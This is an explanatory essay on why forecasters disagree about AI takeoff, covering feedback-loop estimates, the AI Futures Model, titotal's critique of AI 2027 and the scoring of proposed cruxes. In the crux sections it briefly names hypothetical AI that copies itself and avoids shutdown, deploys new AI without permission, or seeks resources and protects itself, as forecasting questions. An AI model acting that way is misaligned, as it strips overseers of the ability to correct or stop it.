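Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. In their model it does if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better software

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the people and compute that go into research have each roughly tripled every year, so they put the return to research at about 1. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by 15%. Anthropic's Claude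 Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and his colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop has been too weak over this period to sustain an acceleration.

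Their product can be compared with the AI Futures Model. When only taste improves, the return to research is 1 ÷ β, and the other two terms together equal m, so the product is m ÷ β. The condition that m exceeds β is the same condition in different notation. The table puts several estimates on this scale, using the survey results that Cunningham and his colleagues report for the last three rows:

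| Situation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model, once AI does all the coding | About 2 |
| AI Futures Model, once AI does all AI research, from taste alone | 0.79 |
| Recent progress, if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive (Anthropic's staff) | 0.56 |
| Recent progress, if 2 times (top of METR's survey of technical workers) | 0.28 |
| Recent progress, if 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 0.14 |

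The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength links to a paper hosted by the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and his colleagues belong. If he uses their values for the other two terms, his estimate implies that AI raised research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. He and someone who trusts Anthropic's staff would then disagree only about how much today's AI adds to research, which a company could measure.

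Both conclusions are sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and his colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of 10 times, which covers the whole process of building a model, not just the first stage of training. With that number and no other change, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7%. The 9% that was too low would then be above the threshold. That 9% is still based on a self-reported productivity figure that nobody in the dispute seems to trust, so this is a poor argument that an explosion has begun. But anyone confident that the loop is weak needs a view on algorithmic progress as well as on productivity.

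The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Faster progress alone wouldn't show that the loop had become self-sustaining. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and he thinks this would largely meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a company can double its pace by buying more chips and hiring more researchers, whereas Cunningham's condition concerns what would happen if it stopped doing both.

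### Are they disputing the same parameter?

Lifland and Naam may disagree much less than they appear to, because Lifland's 0.79 describes a future in which AI has taken over AI research, while Naam's range is based on current data. Both could be right if the loop strengthens as AI takes over more of the work. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress, so he seems to expect little strengthening, and this is probably their main disagreement. A low σ would support him, because the shortage of compute would limit progress more as research labour became more plentiful. A high m would support a fast takeoff.

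Shared notation can hide the difference. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and the paper leaves the possible shortage of experiment compute to future work. Two people who both say σ is below 1 may agree only that research needs many different tasks. The paper does separate two effects of better technology that the word "capability" combines. Better technology gives a company more AI research labour from the same chips, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A forecaster could expect the first effect to happen quickly and the second slowly.

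The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doesn't dispute any of these values. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated the company's research, he argues that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving humans with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. A user could enter part of this view in the model by making tasks poorer substitutes for one another. It would be harder to enter his other argument, that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed, and that AI may make this worse by leading everyone to similar ideas.

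Takeoff models can also leave out *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, from better AI to better research to better AI again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless generation time falls rapidly towards zero. In the AI Futures Model, better software improves research taste immediately, without a new training run. Someone who thinks training runs will always take weeks therefore has a reason to expect a slower takeoff, and neither m nor β represents that reason. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about limits on how quickly consecutive steps can happen, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the bottleneck.

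People can also mean different things by takeoff. Cunningham and his colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon at narrow, easily checked work, such as making algorithms more efficient, than at the broad range of work that matters to the economy. A person who expects the loop to exceed 1 could therefore agree with a skeptic about most of what happens outside AI companies.

Naming these quantities has made the dispute easier to follow, because someone who used to say only that takeoff would be slow can now say whether they doubt that taste improves quickly, that labour can replace compute, or that today's AI helps much. But the evidence on all of these is thin. The estimate of m comes from how AI improved at other things, the estimates of σ support opposite conclusions, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI as a research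 assistant. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be easy to do, but it would test only a doubling, and the rival values of p give nearly the same predictions until labour has grown far more than that.

When Kokotajlo published his forecast in December 2025, he expected little evidence about takeoff to arrive within a year. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. The 38% figure supports his view because it depends on the decision to exempt taste from the limit on experiments. Lifland and a skeptic could swap all their parameter values in the AI Futures Model without testing that decision.

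## When the disagreement lies outside the parameters

Swapping parameter values can't expose a disagreement about the equations, but two people can check whether they have one. Ana enters all of Ben's values in the model and asks whether she would accept the resulting date if she believed his numbers. If she would, she and Ben disagree about parameters, and they can work out which ones. If she would still reject the date, the rest of their disagreement is about the model's structure or something outside the model. Ben then does the same with Ana's values, since he may trust the model more than she does.

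If both have stated final forecasts, they can also measure how much the inputs leave unexplained:

gap between final forecasts = gap between model results + difference between adjustments

Each adjustment is a person's final date minus the date the model gives with their own inputs. Suppose the model gives 2030 for Ana and 2034 for Ben, but Ana's final forecast is 2031 and Ben's is 2040. Ana has added one year and Ben six, so the inputs account for four of the nine years between them and the adjustments account for five. If Ana had also added six years, their final dates would be four years apart and the inputs would seem to account for the whole gap, even though neither of them believes the model. They need to look at each adjustment as well as the difference between the two.

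To find out what kind of disagreement remains, Ben can ask Ana what she would change in the model. She might answer that good research taste can't make up for a shortage of computing power. That is a structural objection, which somebody could write into the equations. If she answers only that models like this usually leave out something important, she is making an out-of-model adjustment. She may not know which kind of disagreement she has until somebody makes the change she asks for and shows her the new date.

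### Giving two models the same inputs

A companion test keeps the inputs fixed and changes the model. Ana and Ben agree on a set of values, enter them in two models and compare the predicted dates. Any difference must come from the models' structure.

Published dates are a poor substitute for this test because they also depend on the data each model used. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI, six years later than GATE's 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's model with newer data moves its date to before GATE's, so it would have been a mistake to attribute the original gap to differences between the two models' equations.

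Even after the update, the remaining gap isn't purely structural, because newer data doesn't make the two models' inputs identical. Ana and Ben would have to give both models the same compute requirement for full automation and match every other input they could. Even then, GATE's economic inputs would have no counterpart in Davidson's model. The AI Futures Project had an easier comparison to make. It ran its older and newer models with Lifland's settings and traced about three of the five years between their results to changes in how the model worked.

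The test also misses any assumption that both models share. Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the compute needed for AGI with a method Ajeya Cotra used in 2020, which starts from the compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Someone who thinks the brain is a bad guide would reject both dates, however closely they matched.

A critic told Lifland that *AI 2027* assumed a software-driven intelligence explosion, and that this made its parameter ranges almost irrelevant. Lifland replied that he sympathised with people who object to a whole framework, because he felt the same to some extent about other work, particularly GATE. But he denied that his own model assumed an explosion. Many of its simulations had none, more than a tenth hadn't reached superintelligence by 2100, and a skeptic could enter values that made an explosion less likely than not. The critic could test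 this reply by entering such values and checking whether the result resembled their own view of the future.

### How far forecasters depart from their own model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post shows how much Lifland changed his model's results before stating his own view:

| Lifland's forecast | Model | Final view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
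| Median time from AC to superintelligence | About 5 years | About 2 years |
| Chance that it takes less than a year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that it takes less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved AC later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, but he made takeoff faster because of what the model leaves out. It omits AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy, and it doesn't let a company with huge amounts of AI labour switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown mistakes would probably slow takeoff too, but he gave these omissions more weight.

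The two adjustments partly cancel in Lifland's date for superintelligence. Adding the medians, which is only roughly right, gives late 2035 for the model and mid-2034 for him. Someone who compared only those dates would see a difference of about a year and a half and miss that he moved one part of the forecast a year and a half and the other three years in the opposite direction.

The model explains Lifland's view of AC fairly well, accounting for about five of the six and a half years he expected to wait, but it explains his view of takeoff much less well. If a skeptic convinced him that research taste improves slowly, the model's takeoff would get longer, but his own forecast might not lengthen by as much. He thinks automating hardware and the economy makes it more likely that superintelligence will follow within three years, even if better taste can't sustain a runaway takeoff. To lengthen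 his forecast further, the skeptic would have to argue about chip factories, which the model doesn't include.

Lifland has named the causes of that adjustment, so it could at least become part of a model, but nobody can write an equation for unknown mistakes. The best evidence for an allowance for unknown mistakes is the forecaster's record. Lifland's record consists mostly of one earlier model, and he was glad he had distrusted the date it gave.

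Kokotajlo's adjustment is harder to determine. He wrote in December that, out of caution, he would put every date a year later than the model's result, which moved AC from 2029 to 2030. But the AI Futures Project's April update gave his median at the end of 2025 as late 2029, so the change may have been smaller. If he added a full year, his adjustment differs from Lifland's by only about half a year, and their settings explain most of the gap between their forecasts. If he added almost nothing, the adjustments explain most of it.

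He also mentioned private information that pointed towards earlier dates, which he planned to take into account within a few months. Other forecasters can't enter private information in a model or judge how much it is worth, so swapping parameter values wouldn't resolve a disagreement that depends on it.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* was wrong in its basic structure, whatever values people entered. The model's goal was a superhuman coder, and the forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a superexponential curve. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. Ignoring the extra speed from AI's help with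 research, the time needed for n doublings is:

months = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The curve therefore reaches every horizon, however long, within 45 months, and its starting point has little effect on the date. Lifland then thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings but only 8 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, those extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

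A Reddit user had tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. titotal accepts that a curve can be a fair approximation for a few years and absurd after that, but he objects that the forecasters gave little reason to choose this curve. They argued, for example, that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this is true of language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

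He also applied part of the model to past years. The equation for how AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Comparing a model with the past is a useful way to check its structure, because people can agree about 2022 even if they disagree completely about 2030.

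Titotal also objected that the simulation didn't use the curve in the write-up of the forecasters' preferred method. The write-up fitted that curve to scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen, which Lifland described as informed by the curve. Two people could therefore have settled an argument over the RE-Bench data without changing the model's output.

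To show how little the data constrains the forecast, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, if the story also explained away any points that didn't fit. He endorsed none of them. The table gives the dates when each reaches Jurkovic's requirement for a superhuman coder and Lifland's:

| Story | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
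| *AI 2027* superexponential curve, Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that stops at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest stories are almost certainly wrong. The AI that METR added in spring 2026 had a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success, far short of 1.5 working months, which is about 250 hours. The other four stories are still possible, including the one in which progress stops at 10 hours. Data can therefore narrow a structural disagreement, but it rules out the extreme curves first and may take years to separate the rest.

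### What the forecasters conceded and disputed

Lifland and Kokotajlo offered titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found. Lifland agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, because titotal had shown that the shorter delay pointed towards slower growth. Lifland also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't represent the model's runs. An update that became public while titotal was finishing his critique had already replaced the fixed 10% with a range.

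At first the two forecasters didn't think the critique would move their overall median much, though Lifland later added that it plausibly would. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports the eventual effect of fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified. In the simpler version of the model, using Lifland's parameters, these repairs moved the median for a superhuman coder by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029.

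In the version of their reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters disagree with most of the criticisms and still deny that the mistakes add up to a bad model. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but leave people better prepared for one. They argue that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better.

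titotal wants strong conceptual reasons or a good match with past data before anyone makes decisions from a model. He declined to offer a forecast of his own because he thought it would be just as shaky, and he recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that nobody can choose such plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the different outcomes are, and that titotal hadn't said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030. Lifland has a point here. A plan that costs little if AGI arrives in 2060 may be useless if it arrives in 2028, and choosing between plans implies some view of the odds. But that is an argument for having rough probabilities, which titotal could accept without trusting a simulation that turns guesses into a smooth curve.

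Nobody can calculate how much of titotal's disagreement with Lifland the inputs explain, because titotal hasn't given a date. But the AI Futures Model could represent his confidence that AI can't cause an explosive takeoff through software alone. A user could make research taste improve slowly relative to how fast ideas get harder to find. This would mostly affect takeoff, so it wouldn't capture his doubts about the date of a superhuman coder.

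Another critic objected to naming a single median. If he were torn between 40 and 50 for some parameter, with no reason to prefer either, he would keep both and everything in between. This differs from entering a wide range in a simulation, which still assigns a probability to every value in the range. He could run the model once at each end and report the interval between the two medians. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely but still found the models useful for thinking about the question. They disagree about what a forecast should express, so changing an input would not resolve the disagreement.

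Users can also reject an assumption without understanding it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes an earlier experiment in which its writer set the probability of superexponential growth in the *AI 2027* code to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. The writer hadn't noticed how strangely the curve behaved or found many of the other problems. A parameter like this helps users who already know what they object to, but other users didn't see what it controlled until someone rewrote the equations and plotted them.

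### When the model forecasts the wrong thing

Some critics could accept every date a model produces and still disagree with the people who built it. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who call their position "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies, professions and regulators are slow to change how they work even after a technology is ready. They also think people can keep control of AI through ordinary means such as regulation, auditing and secure design, and that a more capable system doesn't automatically gain more power. In their view, AI's effects on the world depend much more on the pace of adoption and the quality of control than on the speed of research inside AI companies.

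Someone with this position could enter all of Lifland's values, accept that AC will arrive in the early 2030s, and still expect people to run most hospitals, courts and offices for decades afterwards. The usual test would then find no disagreement between the two, although they would recommend very different policies. They would also need to ask what each expects to happen in the decade after the model's date. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration held a similar position. They expected powerful AI this century but did not expect it to become dominant until centuries later.

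But research speed may affect whether adoption is slow. Unlike a factory waiting for electric motors, an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes. If superintelligence followed AC within two years, as Lifland expects, the systems available for adoption would be far more capable than anything hospitals or courts had refused before, and past technologies would be a weaker guide. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that takeoff would go like this, so part of their disagreement with Lifland is about quantities in the model. The rest is about whether institutions could hold back a superintelligence if one existed, which the model doesn't cover.

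In late 2025 the two sides published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that researchers haven't worked out how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing. Their agreement about strong AGI turns much of a clash between worldviews into the question of whether it will arrive soon. They could put probabilities on that if they also agreed on how to recognise it.

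*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces such disputes to beliefs about history. Specialists mostly debate technical matters, such as whether computing power will run out, which encourages everyone else to defer to them. The paper argues that the deeper disagreement is about how technological change happens, a subject on which engineers have no special authority. It contrasts two stylised camps, so it can't show how much of the gap between any two forecasters comes from their views of history, but it does suggest why new benchmark results rarely settle the argument. Two people can agree that electricity took decades to transform factories and still disagree about whether AI is similar enough to expect the same delay.

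### Disagreements in conversation

People can also look for these disagreements by talking. In a 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI, compared their medians for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo expected this in 4 years, Cotra in 13 and Erdil in 40. All three had spent a long time on the question and knew the existing models well.

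Their candidate cruxes included how far AI's skills would transfer to tasks unlike those in its training, which a model might represent through the compute or time horizon it requires. Another was whether governments would slow AI down, which partly concerns what the forecast is supposed to assume. They also discussed whether to add time because large projects nearly always take longer than people expect, which is an adjustment made outside the model. Discussing these cruxes doesn't show how many of the 36 years between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts each one explains.

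In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in a much larger set of conversations, nearly all the episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, broke the argument for each conclusion into premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 made the final decision.

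The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged that 82% of these conclusions contradicted each other, and looked for the premises on which the two arguments diverged. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, each kind's share of the divergences would match its share of the premises:

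| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 37% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 25% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 16% |
| Definitions | 5% | 3% |

One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements, four of which depended on a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two were whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's habit of inventing defences against new technology would help with a disaster that allows no second attempt. Both men regarded human extinction as unacceptable.

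If these results are right, people arguing about existential risk mostly disagree about how the world works and what will happen. A shared model can express many forecasts as parameters, but causal claims are often about which equations the model should contain. The pattern differs for other subjects. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 48% of the root divergences, which are those that don't depend on any other. In arguments about AI companions, value judgements made up 33% of all divergences, compared with 26% of premises, though the researchers had too few conclusions to be confident in this difference.

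The method has several weaknesses. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with summaries written by language models, not with the original conversations. Nobody similarly checked the step that matters most here, deciding where two people disagree and labelling the disagreement. The evidence for that step is how often the models agreed, but models trained on similar text could agree and both be wrong. DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in 74% of cases, and in 60% they also traced it to the same premises.

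The models also had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one such premise, and speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind. The finding that values matter little therefore depends partly on how well the models guessed what people value. Koçak and colleagues point out that in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where people had weeks to state their values openly, the dispute was also mainly about forecasts and causes.

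The share for current facts may be low because people mention so many obvious ones. Yampolskiy's argument, for example, includes the premise that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Premises like this add to the count of facts but give people nothing to dispute, so including many of them could make people seem to agree about the facts.

The labels are least suited to objections like titotal's. When a disagreement about whether some evidence or method justifies a belief didn't fit any of the five labels, the researchers classified it as a value judgement. They did this for one of the differences between the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that claims about existential risk from AI can't be tested, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that risk. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for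 a belief. The distrust of long theoretical arguments among skeptics in the 2023 study is a dispute about grounds for belief, and a count of causal claims and forecasts could easily leave it out.

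## Checking that a proposed crux matters

Two people who talk through a disagreement usually finish with a list of possible cruxes, but many of these may not matter to either person. For six of the 33 quick questions in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median participant on each side expected to learn nothing about the risk of existential catastrophe from the answer. One of the six was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them, a commonly discussed policy.

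A proposed crux can fail because everyone already knows the answer, or because the answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores that account for both problems. *Value of information* (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer is likely to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

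### What one person expects to learn

Let U be the final outcome, here an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be a "yes" answer to the proposed crux. P(U|C) is the probability of U if the answer is yes, and P(U|¬C) is its probability if the answer is no. Participants stated P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The researchers calculated P(U|¬C) from the rule that a consistent person's forecast today is the weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later:

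P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

VOI is the average distance between today's forecast and the later one:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If p is correct, KL(p ‖ q) is how much better they would score on average by forecasting p instead of q. Every probability in the VOI formula comes from the same person, so the result is how much that person expects to learn, and they may be wrong.

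No question can be worth more than learning whether U itself happens, which gives an upper limit:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(¬U) × log P(¬U)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two hypothetical participants, each considering a different question. The last three rows of this table apply the formulas with logarithms to base 10, which also reproduce the maximum values in their report:

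| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned participant, a "yes" is good news, and the forecast that follows it has a KL divergence of 0.0536 from today's. A "no" is mildly bad news, with a divergence of 0.0025. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two answers, 20% and 80%, gives a VOI of 0.0127. The skeptic's question has a much lower VOI but a higher share of the maximum, because someone at 1% has little uncertainty to begin with.

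The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. However, the KL divergence alone is almost nine times larger for the second change. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. The share of the maximum is therefore better for comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

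The 5.2% and 9.5% figures also make the questions look more valuable than they are. Each is roughly the score that the median participant in a group gave to their own best question, and the best question differed from person to person. Choosing the highest of more than 30 rough estimates favours questions whose value the person happened to overestimate. No single question resolving by 2030 scored above 2.5% for the median participant in either group.

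### How far two people might converge

VOD compares two people's disagreement before and after they learn the answer. If their forecasts of U are a and b, the researchers measure the disagreement in both directions and add the results:

disagreement = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if "yes" + (1 − w) × disagreement if "no"]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C). The researchers convert each estimate to odds, multiply the two, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. VOD therefore uses each person's forecasts of U but weights them by w, which may match neither person's estimate of P(C). A positive VOD means the two people's forecasts of U should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

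The best shared crux was METR's possible discovery, by 2030, of AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
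| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22.17%. With that weight, the logarithmic disagreement falls from 0.4928 to about 0.4665. The researchers calculate this as a 5.35% reduction and apply it to the 22.7-point gap, which leaves 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. By either method, learning the answer to the question narrows the gap by only about one point on average.

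A "yes" would make Blake and Yael disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move. All of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would reassure Yael. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, the question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. It made no difference for many other pairs, and a few would disagree more. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be reassuring, since it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

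### The limit on expected changes of mind

Forecasters with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. Anyone who expected to be more worried on average in 2030 would have a reason to raise their forecast today. In the first example, the concerned participant's forecast has an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points and a 20% chance of falling by 18.8. The participant will probably become more worried, but the possible rise and fall cancel out on average.

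Participant 21, a skeptic who had put the risk at 0.000001%, remarked on a call during the project that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realised that the forecast might be too low and proposed a tenfold increase. The participant eventually raised it to 0.0001%, but admitted to "very little in the way of logic" behind the last revision.

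The same rule implies that if the two sides move much closer together, the concerned side will usually do most of the moving, according to both sides' own forecasts. A skeptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median. Someone at 20% could consistently assign about an 80% chance to falling to 0.1%, provided that they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe.

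The rule also explains the expected convergence between Blake and Yael. The average gap stays at 22.7 points when weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. He thinks she overestimates the chance of bad news, so he expects her to be pleasantly surprised. If they agreed about the chance of a "yes", neither could expect the answer to bring them closer on average, so VOD can be positive only if they disagree about that chance.

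To close a large gap, forecasters also need to agree about what the answer would mean. In another of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happens would remove 99% of their disagreement, in expectation.

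The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would close much of the gap, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This isn't logically necessary, as Alice and Bob show, but it seems true of people who have argued for weeks, since they tend to differ over several questions and over what each answer would imply. Their cruxes may also overlap. If METR finds these dangerous abilities, AI is also more likely to write and deploy new AI without permission, so learning that the second had happened too would close less of the gap than its score suggests. Participants never said how the questions were related, so nobody can add up the scores to find how much of the gap the questions would close together.

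### Which questions ranked high

This table gives the median share of the maximum VOI for some of the questions that were due to resolve by 2030:

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
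| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI by itself sways a democratic election | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The METR question is the only one in the table that scored well with both groups, but its rank depends on the measure. Among skeptics, it ranks second by share of the maximum but eighth by median VOI. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined the skeptics' conditional forecasts with the concerned group's estimates of P(C),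 the median VOI was more than 100 times higher. The concerned group therefore expected the skeptics to learn far more from the question than the skeptics did, which suggests that the two groups could make a bet.

The question about economic growth scored zero partly because 4% growth isn't very surprising. Participants pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000, and more than half of each group saw no clear link to AI risk. Explosive growth, which the researchers defined as world output jumping by more than 15% in a year by 2070, mattered far more to the concerned group, scoring 8.93% with them and 0.02% with the skeptics. The concerned group's median probability for it was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried if it happened, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought it would show that people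 could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. For the median pair, learning the answer would widen the gap by about 5%.

Many milestones in AI ability also scored low. Both groups thought AI would probably be able to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the median skeptic's forecast was the same whether it could or not. This fits the skeptics' expectation that AI would become powerful this century without killing everyone. They had less to learn from testing whether AI was powerful than from testing whether it was dangerous. Whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions was a somewhat better shared crux, and learning the answer would close nearly 3% of the gap for the median pair.

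Some questions scored lower because of how they were worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero with both. One participant thought the behaviour wouldn't be difficult to demonstrate, and another said the forecast depended almost entirely on who was judging.

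Each group's highest-scoring question was about the opinions of people like themselves. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, and the median skeptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became more worried. If a peer's change of mind mainly signals new information, as the study's researchers think, these high scores reflect a large amount of unspecified evidence. Such a question helps predict what someone will believe in 2030, but it does little to show what two people disagree about, because it doesn't specify what the peers would have learned. A pair who find a crux like this could then ask what would change those peers' minds.

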